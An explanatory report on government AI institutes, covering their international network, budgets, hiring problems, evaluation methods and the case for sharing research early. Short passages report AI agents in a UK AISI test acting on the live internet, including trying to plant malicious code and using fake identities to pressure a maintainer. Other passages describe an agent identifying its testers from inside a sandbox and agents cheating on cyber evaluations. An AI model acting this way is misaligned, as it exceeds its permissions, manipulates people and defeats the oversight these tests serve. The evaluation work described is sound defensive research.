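# Limited capacity at government AI institutes and how sharing research early can reduce duplicated work

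## What are government AI institutes, and how are they linked?

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. By September 2026 there were many more. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists institutes in the UK, the US, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union, and Germany is now building one. All except the Indian and German institutes belong to an international network, whose members meet to compare methods and agree on how to test models.

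The UK set the pattern for government AI institutes. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute two months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the UK, US and Japanese institutes together because each was part of government, did technical work, had a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and had no power to regulate. Institutes do three kinds of work, all of which involve testing. They do research, mostly experiments on how to test models and make them safer. They help to write standards, which range from a suggested test procedure to guidance for a whole industry. They also act as go-betweens for governments, companies and scientists, at home and abroad. Some later governments gave this work to an existing body,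 as Singapore did with its Digital Trust Centre.

The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 to signal a focus on crime and national security. Later that year, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). According to Wählisch, its new mission put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. By October 2026 the US body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. US CAISI is still the more convenient name because most of the literature predates the change, and the "US"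 distinguishes it from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which has the same initials.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month and lets an institute use it now. This is called pre-deployment access. It may be just an account on the developer's servers, or it may include a version with the safeguards switched off, so that testers can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them.

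The institute first decides what it wants to know. Members of the international network agree that evaluators should do this before they build anything, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary from February 2026. Here the question is whether the model would let an unskilled criminal break into a company's computers. The question is based on a risk model, an account of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. In this one, the criminal rents the model and points it at a firm with out-of-date software, and the model does the part that used to take years of training. Not all evaluators always work from a risk model, and the members left open whether they should.

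The institute next chooses the tasks. The easiest option is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. But many benchmarks are public, so their answers may be in a model's training data. A public benchmark may also measure a general skill that is only loosely related to the harm in question. The institute therefore builds 40 tasks of its own. Each is a small network of practice machines with a secret line of text on one of them, and the model passes if it retrieves the text.

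Breaking into a network takes many steps, so the testers run the model as an agent. A program connects the model to tools such as a command line. It runs each command the model writes and returns the result, until the model finishes or uses up its budget. This all happens in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the agent can reach only the practice machines.

A sandbox that fails to contain an AI agent is itself a danger. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026, agents in a UK AISI evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. UK AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The institute's staff found the problem, and it published an account of what happened.

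In the invented case, the agent solves 12 of the 40 tasks on the first run. The low score may be due more to a clumsy set-up than to the model. The testers rewrite the instructions, supply better tools, raise the time limit and allow several attempts, and the score rises to 22. This is called elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test measures what a model can really do. How far to take it depends on the question. A determined criminal would also make such adjustments, so a test of criminal misuse should aim for the best performance the testers can get, whereas a test of how well the model works in an ordinary office should copy ordinary use. Testers can never be sure that they have found the model's best performance, since another week of work might have added three more tasks.

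Then someone has to read the transcripts, which log everything the agent did. In two of the 22 successes, the agent had found the secret text in a file that a task builder left behind by mistake. Counting those two as failures lowers the score to 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. Because there are so few tasks, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 65 per cent, even if the 40 are a fair sample of the attacks in question. If an institute in another country tested a rival model on a similar set and got 45 per cent, nobody could tell from the scores which model was more dangerous. If that institute had also used different tools and time limits, the two scores would hardly be comparable.

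The last step is the report, which the network's members want to open with findings that policymakers can follow. They want it to describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation used and any remaining doubts. They also want enough detail for others to repeat the test, which is hard to reconcile with keeping dangerous methods out of circulation. The developer may see the full report, while the public sees a summary or nothing. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), US CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

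The example is also simple because it concerns only a model. People use systems, which combine a model with the instructions, filters, data and software that a company puts around it. The members agree that evaluators should test systems as well, but have not yet settled how.

### Testers and regulators

If the 50 per cent figure alarms the institute, it can tell the developer and its own government, but in most countries it cannot order the developer to strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for another round of testing. It had access to the model only because the developer chose to cooperate. Unlike a regulator, which has legal powers over the firms it examines, an institute relies on its expertise and goodwill. Wählisch sees a bad incentive here, because an institute that criticises a company too sharply may lose access to its next model. Companies can also advertise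 that a government tested their product without disclosing what the testers found.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that interest groups want it clearly separate from the regulators so that developers will trust it. The government has agreed to a purely non-regulatory mandate. The arrangement is a little awkward for now, because the institute's initial core draws on staff and resources from two regulators, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency.

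An institute without powers can still have influence if it is close to people who have them. US CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that such closeness could lead officials to soften or bury findings. Others expected it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

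The EU AI Office is the exception, because it is both a regulator and a safety institute. It enforces the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, and Araujo and colleagues describe its remit as the whole EU AI market. It also has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. It has both roles partly because of timing. The European Commission planned the Office around the Act and added the duties of a safety institute only later, when governments announced their network, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the Brussels think tank CFG.

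CFG thought the fit was poor. A company may be less frank with an examiner that can also penalise it, and a body with a law to enforce has less time for open-ended science. As evidence, the brief noted that the Office had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch, while the UK body had published its first progress report within 81 days. Slow hiring in a new office is weak evidence that the two roles conflict. The Office also has an advantage over the other institutes, because its questions to developers are backed by law.

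### The Network

The links between institutes began with a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU undertook to support the creation of institutes and encourage networks among them. The US convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Participants committed to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, but only "as appropriate", so each can decide what to withhold.

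The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not members, while Kenya joined without signing it. India is not a member, although it has an institute and hosted a summit in February 2026 at which the Network planned to meet. China is not a member either. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that China had a domestic network of AI safety organisations with little government involvement.

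In early December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, with US CAISI as host. They renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "Safety" from the title as the UK and US institutes had already done. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became Network Coordinator, and has led the drafting of common guidance in that role during 2026. National aims remain alongside the shared science. In a February 2026 notice, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses US CAISI, said its centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network's discussions.

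The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, as they completed their first best practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members, and no new member appears to have joined by late November. Germany is the most likely to join next. Its joint statements with the UK and France point towards membership, and Pralle and colleagues report that by early August the initial core of its institute was already in contact with its counterparts in both countries.

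### The argument for sharing early

Members of a network like this can tell one another about their work before or after they publish it. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr (2025), a researcher at King's College London, argues for sharing before publication. The paper addresses the two institutes that had the most to share, since they are in the same countries as leading AI companies and UK AISI had comparatively long experience of testing.

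She argues that even the UK and US institutes have less capacity than their goals require, so they gain from any partner able to take on part of the work. She mostly implies, rather than states, that partners who don't know what the others are working on will repeat some of it. If more institutes instead get early access to research agendas, preliminary results, evaluation methods and possibly software, they can build on existing work and are more likely to add something new. The UK and US institutes then reach their own goals sooner.

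In the invented case above, a partner that heard about the 40 break-in tasks in the first week could work on biological risks instead, or write versions of the tasks in its own language. If it didn't hear until the day of publication, it might already have built 40 nearly identical tasks.

Thurnherr wants to reduce *unnecessary* duplication, which means repeated work that adds no new check, variation or local knowledge. This differs from replication, which means deliberately repeating a study to find out whether its result holds. She warns that a young field with no duplication at all could end up relying on too few approaches. She also acknowledges that sharing takes staff time and that some information is too sensitive to share. Her argument is a single paragraph without figures, and she doesn't estimate how much work the institutes repeat or how much staff time early sharing would save.

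## How much money and how many people do they have?

UK AISI has the largest known budget of any institute, at about £60 million a year. US CAISI has up to $10 million, roughly an eighth as much, and the Canadian institute has an average of C$10 million. The table below has figures from mid-November 2026. It separates annual budgets from awards that cover several years or have no stated period, because adding them together would count some of the money twice.

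| Institute | Parent body | Annual budget | Multi-year or other awards | Total and technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m in 2025/26; £60m in 2026/27 | £240m for 2026/27 to 2029/30, which includes the £60m; an extra £120m announced in October 2026, period not stated | Unknown |
| US CAISI | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 | None known | Unknown |
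| Canadian institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$10m on average | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Unknown |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Institutes of Australia, France, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

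The budget documents for the top three list funding but not the number of posts, and the Associated Press calls US CAISI "tiny" without giving a number. Budgets give only a rough idea of how large a team could be. If a specialist costs an institute $250,000 a year, including salary, pension, equipment and office space, then $10 million spent only on specialists would pay for 40, and £60 million would pay for about 320. The real numbers are probably lower, because the money also has to cover grants, administration and computing for tests.

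### The UK's three figures

Writers on UK AISI quote three different sums for its funding, and it isn't obvious how they fit together. An opinion article in Mint, for example, says the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. A reader could easily take the £240 million for a lump sum on top of the annual budget.

According to the parent department's spending plans (DSIT, 2025), the £66 million is the planned budget for 2025/26, the financial year that ended in March 2026. The £240 million is the total for the following four years, at £60 million a year. It comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the government set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main programme for AI.

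DSIT says the money is to maintain the institute's current operations. That is a little optimistic, since £60 million is 9 per cent less than the year before and the budget stays flat until 2030. If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million bought in 2026/27. DSIT's total research and development budget grows faster than prices over the same period, and UK AISI's share of it is about 0.4 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because DSIT can move money between years and programmes, and the plans leave out any costs it books outside research and development budgets.

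The extra £120 million came with the Budget of October 2026. A few days earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had announced the money for testing, research and the development of technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum among the Budget's measures. The Treasury did not say over what period the £120 million would be spent, although it did give a period for another item in the package, an extra £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute.

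UK AISI's annual budget depends on the period over which the government spends the £120 million. If the government spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year. If it starts in the current financial year, the institute will have £90 million a year for four years. If it spends everything in one year, the institute will have £180 million that year and then drop back to £60 million, which would make it harder to hire permanent staff. The period may be three years, since that would fit the end of the current Spending Review, but this is a guess.

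The Associated Press puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the UK's, apparently excluding the new funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the US figure, and the older figure of £66 million is nearly nine times.

Even UK AISI's budget is small compared with those of the companies it tests. The same Budget package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury. At face value, the full amount is more than three years of UK AISI's planned core budget, though credits are prepaid use of a company's models and probably cost the company less than that.

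### What Congress has offered US CAISI

Congress provided up to $10 million for US CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* describes the 2026 money, part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, as funding to expand the centre, but it was not an increase.

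The work did expand. The fiscal 2026 deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. In early June 2026 the White House asked developers, by executive order, for early access to their models, and by October US CAISI had a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before release, according to Reuters.

The main attempt to raise the budget is H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would give US CAISI a basis in law for the first time and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations act, so the centre could receive less. Even full funding would total $120 million over the six years, less than the $161 million that the UK added in a single Budget.

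Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. On 4 June, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a much larger AI bill that authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Three weeks later, the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363 with a fifth of that amount. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, but not one that would make the bill harder to pass. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

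Members of both parties supported more money, but the committee unanimously sent the bill forward at $20 million. According to the House Science Committee record, members also added to the centre's duties by approving an amendment requiring US CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development (AI systems doing research on AI with little human involvement). At a hearing in July, Obernolte repeated that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year. He is well placed to judge, as the bill's sponsor and a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, but his figure is an estimate and he did not break it down into staff, computing and other costs.

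H.R. 9363 is not law. By 17 September, none of the AI bills the committee cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said at the time that the parts of his original package could be combined into one bill for a vote in December. The Senate would also have to pass it.

The regular budget for fiscal 2027 was also late. In July the House passed a stopgap measure to fund the government until 4 December (Bullis, 2026, *House jams through funding patch to avert shutdown through December*). Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's funding, which here would be $10 million a year. The bill that would set the centre's funding for the full year, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks after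 the fiscal year began. An institute will find it hard to offer three-year jobs when it doesn't know its budget for the current year.

### Canada's smaller budget and borrowed researchers

Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The figure comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament. That averages C$10 million a year, though the government may have planned to spend less at the start and more later. The note calls the money an "initial investment", so more could follow.

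The Canadian institute does relatively little of its research with its own staff. A dedicated office in the department handles policy and relations with other countries. The institute pays the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to run the research that scientists choose, and CIFAR gives grants to experts in Canada and abroad. CIFAR announced ten short projects in June 2025, and two larger ones started that November, including one on fake evidence in the courts. The institute has an agreement with the National Research Council, a public research body, for research that the government chooses. The two organizations began 13 projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous agents.

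This makes it hard to compare institutes by size. A count of the people in the Canadian office would leave out most of those who do its research. The US figure has a similar problem because US CAISI is part of NIST and can presumably call on colleagues paid from the other $45 million of NIST's AI money. An institute can therefore do more than its own budget would allow if its partners are willing to lend it people with the right skills.

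### Who can give and who mainly receives

UK AISI's planned £60 million is about 10 to 12 times the Canadian institute's average budget, if a Canadian dollar is worth 65 to 80 US cents. If the extra £120 million is spread over three years, the ratio rises to about 17 to 21. These are the largest and smallest of only three known budgets, so the gap across the whole Network could be wider, particularly if another institute has little money of its own.

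Judging by budgets alone, UK AISI is the only one of the two institutes Thurnherr addressed that still stands out as a giver. US CAISI looks more like the Canadian institute. At $20 million a year, it would have a quarter of UK AISI's planned £60 million. At $100 million, it would have more than that, but still less than the roughly $134 million UK AISI would have if its new money were spread over three years.

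Institutes can contribute knowledge as well as money. US CAISI is in the same country as most of the leading developers and has tested their models before release, so it may know things that no partner could buy. But it has stopped publishing, and it may also have become more reluctant to share privately. Smaller institutes can supply local knowledge. Canada, for instance, contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests led by Singapore and the UK. Most members will probably still receive more methods and software than they give, and one government's decision about its institute's budget could affect all of them.

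Receiving shared work also takes staff time, because someone has to read a partner's draft, try out its software and decide whether either is useful. If that takes one specialist's full time, an institute with ten specialists gives up a tenth of its capacity, while one with 300 gives up about 0.3%. Thurnherr's argument therefore depends partly on whether institutes share work in a form that a small team can use quickly. A partner with ten specialists could do more with a short description of planned work and a contact person than with a large folder of unfinished results.

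### Why specialists are hard to hire

In July 2026, Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whether US CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios said it could benefit from more. According to FedScoop, he explained that government has difficulty recruiting in general, and that people who can test AI models are even harder to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He was not neutral, since the Commerce Secretary had invited him and the National Cyber Director to help manage the centre about three months earlier, according to a report by The Information relayed by Reuters. But he also spoke for an administration that had tried to cut NIST's budget, which makes his support for more money a little more telling.

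Governments usually pay by grade, so that people of similar seniority earn similar amounts across departments. This keeps pay predictable and limits favouritism, but leaves managers little room to match outside offers. An AI company can pay what it thinks a person is worth and add shares. Institutes have other attractions, such as public service and a chance to see models from several rival developers, but these have to make up for a large difference in pay.

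Some of the work also requires security clearance. For example, testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon may involve classified information. Vetting can take months, and good candidates with company offers may not wait. It may also rule out foreign nationals, who make up a considerable part of the AI workforce.

People who have worked at AI companies know the models well, but governments may not trust them to be independent. In April 2026 US CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost his job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing Washington Post reporting, attributes this to the White House learning that he had worked for Anthropic. An examiner's ties to a company whose models the institute tests are a reasonable concern, but a government that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of its best candidates, and after this case some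 may not apply.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. He left after three months, and NIST's director has since run the centre alongside his own agency. The Associated Press reports other departures. Frequent changes of director probably make hiring harder, since a new director may have different priorities and recruits can't be sure what they will work on.

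Kratsios suggested bringing talented people into government for a limited time, on "tours of duty". This could help, because someone who would not accept a government salary for ten years may accept it for two. It also means constant turnover. Suppose an institute has 40 specialists who each stay for two years and need six months to learn its tools and methods. Twenty of them leave every year, and they spend a quarter of their paid time learning the job. If they stayed for four years, that share would fall to an eighth.

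Good records and common software would reduce these losses. If partner institutes used the same tools, a specialist who moved between them would have less to learn, and the colleagues left behind could ask a partner for help. Short appointments also make early sharing harder, because sharing depends on people in different countries knowing and trusting one another, and those relationships may end when someone leaves.

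### Would larger budgets be enough?

A larger budget would almost certainly help US CAISI. Its funding has stayed at $10 million while its duties have grown, and even OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Assuming each specialist costs $250,000, $100 million would pay for 400 people, compared with 40 on its current budget. If the centre had to pay twice as much to attract them, it could afford only 200. It might not be able to hire even that many of the people it most needs, because H.R. 9363 caps the number of "critical technical experts" it may employ. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too, saying that the right number was not yet clear.

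UK AISI is closer to the point where hiring limits it more than funding does. It has eight times the budget of its US counterpart, and the extra £120 million arrives at the same time as several other new public projects that need similar skills. The Budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go rogue, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The AI Biosecurity Lab will also be recruiting. In the short run, these bodies may mostly hire experts from one another or from universities. The government is also setting up a centre in Manchester to train cyber and AI experts, but its trainees will need some years before they can lead a difficult evaluation.

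With more money, an institute can ease its shortage of specialists without hiring more of them. It can buy more computing so that its experts spend less time waiting for results, hire software engineers to take over routine work, or pay outside researchers, as Canada does. These measures help less with the parts of an evaluation that depend most on experience, such as choosing the right question or noticing that a model passed a test for the wrong reason.

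Money therefore seems to be a tighter limit than the supply of specialists in the US, and probably in Canada. In the UK, a shortage of specialists is likely to be the bigger constraint, at least once the new funding arrives. Figures on unfilled posts and how long they take to fill would be much better evidence than budgets.

The value of early sharing depends on whether an institute is short of money or people. If it is short of money but could hire more people, avoiding a month of duplicated work saves it a month's salary. If it cannot find another specialist at any salary it is allowed to pay, the month saved is worth as much as the work the specialist does instead. That could be far more than a month's salary if a developer has just offered access to a dangerous new model and nobody else is free to test it.

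## Why does testing take so much effort, and how do institutes ration it?

Running a model through a finished test can be one of the cheaper parts of an evaluation. In cyber tests published in March 2026, UK AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per attempt. The attempts cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. UK AISI has 71 such tasks, so five attempts at each would cost $3,550 per model at $10 an attempt. That is less than four days of a specialist's time at $250,000 a year.

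People's time accounts for much of the remaining resources that testing requires. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the resources needed to develop an evaluation from those needed to run it. Most of the work involves both developing and running evaluations.

| Work | Paid once for each test | Paid again for each model |
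|---|---|---|
| Task design | Experts write the tasks and try them out | Repairs when a model exposes a fault |
| Human baseline | Experts take the test themselves | Nothing, unless the tasks change |
| Elicitation | Basic tools and instructions | Adjusting both to suit the new model |
| Computing | A few trial runs | Every attempt at every task |
| Containment | Building the sandbox | Monitoring, and stronger barriers for abler agents |
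| Reading transcripts | Deciding what to look for | The reading |
| Checking the scoring | Writing the rules and testing them | Checking a sample of scores by hand |

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test as a model, and it can change how the model's score should be interpreted. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that experts averaged 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology on its private question sets. A model that scored 45 per cent on both would be slightly worse than the chemistry experts and better than the biology experts. Baselines for long tasks take a lot of expert time. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step network attack, so timing five experts would take about 100 hours.

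Institutes have to repeat elicitation work for new models because instructions that suit one model may suit another badly. They also have to revisit containment, since a sandbox that held last year's agents may not hold newer ones. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent that worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was testing it and the identity of one of the operators. In October, after agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, the institute reported on new security measures and the work still to do.

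Reading transcripts is slow, but a pass rate alone can mislead. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Software bugs can also distort the results. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Five attempts at 71 tasks produce 355 transcripts, which would take a specialist almost five weeks to read at half an hour each. UK AISI has built software that helps readers find relevant passages, but someone still has to judge them.

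The amount of work needed to check scores depends on the task. A program can easily tell whether an agent has retrieved a secret line of text. Judging whether a laboratory plan would work is harder, and evaluators often use another language model to grade such answers. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends comparing these automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

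### Why the load grows

Developers release models often. One set of UK AISI experiments covered 12 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between April 2025 and April 2026, or about one a month from two companies. US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Institutes must spend the resources in the table's last column again for each new model.

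Tests also become saturated, which means that strong models all score so high, say 95 per cent, that the test can no longer distinguish between them. According to UK AISI, models could do cyber security tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience in 2023, and tasks suited to someone with more than ten years' experience in 2025. Models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5 per cent in late 2023 to above 40 per cent. To measure the next model, an institute has to pay for harder tasks and a new baseline, so it pays the "one-off" costs again every year or two.

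The third reason is that agents now need more computing power to show what they can do. In the March 2026 study, UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. About 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

UK AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The budget doubles about four and a half times over that range, so each doubling adds 5 to 6 points. At that rate, gaining another 5 or 6 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and 5 or 6 more would take 200 million.

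### How much do larger budgets reveal?

The 12 models come from a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at UK AISI. They ran six of the models on five public benchmarks and added data from two of UK AISI's cyber tests, which covered ten models between them. On the public benchmarks, the researchers raised the token limit well above the usual level, let the agent replace old parts of its record with a summary when it ran short of space, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten separate attempts at every task and received feedback on whether each answer was right in five of them. The cyber tests had five attempts per task, all with this feedback.

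| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

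UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that software performance rose by about 25 per cent when the token budget increased from 1 million to 10 million. The table shows smaller gains on the two software benchmarks because it starts from the top of the usual range, where agents have already made most of the gain. On HealthBench, the starting budget was small, but raising it several hundredfold still made almost no difference. Extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

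Some of these results are rough. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any right answer is reasonable for hacking, because a criminal can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but less reasonable for medical advice, because a patient who gets several answers may not know which to trust.

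Newer models gained more from a larger token budget, so a low limit is increasingly misleading. UK AISI measures cyber ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year's releases, the trend in task length was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget. Two institutes using different budgets could therefore test the same model competently and give their governments very different accounts of it.

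Longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI estimates, in work it has not yet published in full, that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. In the March study, an attempt that used all 50 million tokens cost less than $60. At that price, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200. Five such attempts at each of 71 tasks could cost $426,000 per model, so computing would no longer be one of the cheaper parts of testing.

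UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are found by raising the limit until the model stops solving new tasks, and is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Irregular has proposed a simpler guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $5 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce four, and ten at $30 produce five. The cost per success is $50, then $25, then $60, so the middle budget gives the best value. But a hostile government might be willing to pay $60 per success, so an institute that wants to know the worst case should also test above the budget with the lowest cost per success.

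### How institutes choose what to test

In July 2026, the French institute, INESIA, published advice titled *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA recommends that evaluators start from the decision the test will inform, including who will make it and which results would change what happens next. It also recommends that they begin with light tests, go deeper where those show a signal, and report the limits of the work.

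In the earlier example of the 40 break-in tasks, the institute might be deciding whether to urge the developer to strengthen its safeguards before release. If it would do so at any score above 20 per cent, a result of 50 per cent with an interval from 35 to 65 is precise enough. Another week spent narrowing the interval would not change that decision, and the testers could spend the week on biological risks instead. They would need more precision only for a comparison with the rival that scored 45 per cent.

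Mougan and colleagues, many of whom work at the EU AI Office, draw similar advice from EU law. In *Science*, they ask how much testing a regulator may fairly require of a developer. EU measures must be proportionate, which they break down into three conditions. An evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning that no cheaper or less intrusive test would work as well. And its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They judge suitability by whether a test is realistic, can detect changes in performance, relates to the specific risk and follows sound measurement practice.

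Mougan and colleagues compare three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the pieces of code that contain the weakness. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing the test is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers many more weaknesses and appears to be the most expensive. They suggest that a regulator could start by requiring HonestCyberEval and use the other two only if there are signs of higher risk.

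A light test in this sense is an easy one, but it should still allow plenty of computing. If an agent fails because it runs out of tokens halfway through a task, the failure is weak evidence of what it could do. An institute that wants a quick first look should therefore give the model hints and a large token budget on a few tasks, rather than a small budget on many.

The article gives no cost figures for the three tests, and the authors accept that the final choice requires judgement. Their regulator's problem is also easier than an institute's in one respect, because the regulator weighs a single developer's burden against what a test would reveal. An institute must also choose between risks, and no statistical method can determine whether a month is better spent on cyber attacks or on fraud.

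### Stopping a test early

Once an institute has chosen a test, it has to decide how many times to run it. Models' outputs are partly random, so evaluators usually repeat each task a fixed number of times, even when the answer is clear early on. UK AISI's free tool optstop checks results as they come in and stops each part of a test once its results are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method.

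The evaluator first sorts the trials into groups, such as one model on one type of task, puts the tasks in random order so that the easy ones don't all come first, and sets a target for precision. As results arrive, optstop estimates the success rate for each task and for the whole group. Each estimate has a 97 per cent credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with 97 per cent probability if the statistical model is right. Testing stops early if the interval is narrower than the target, or if it has almost stopped shrinking and more trials would add little. Otherwise the test runs to its planned end.

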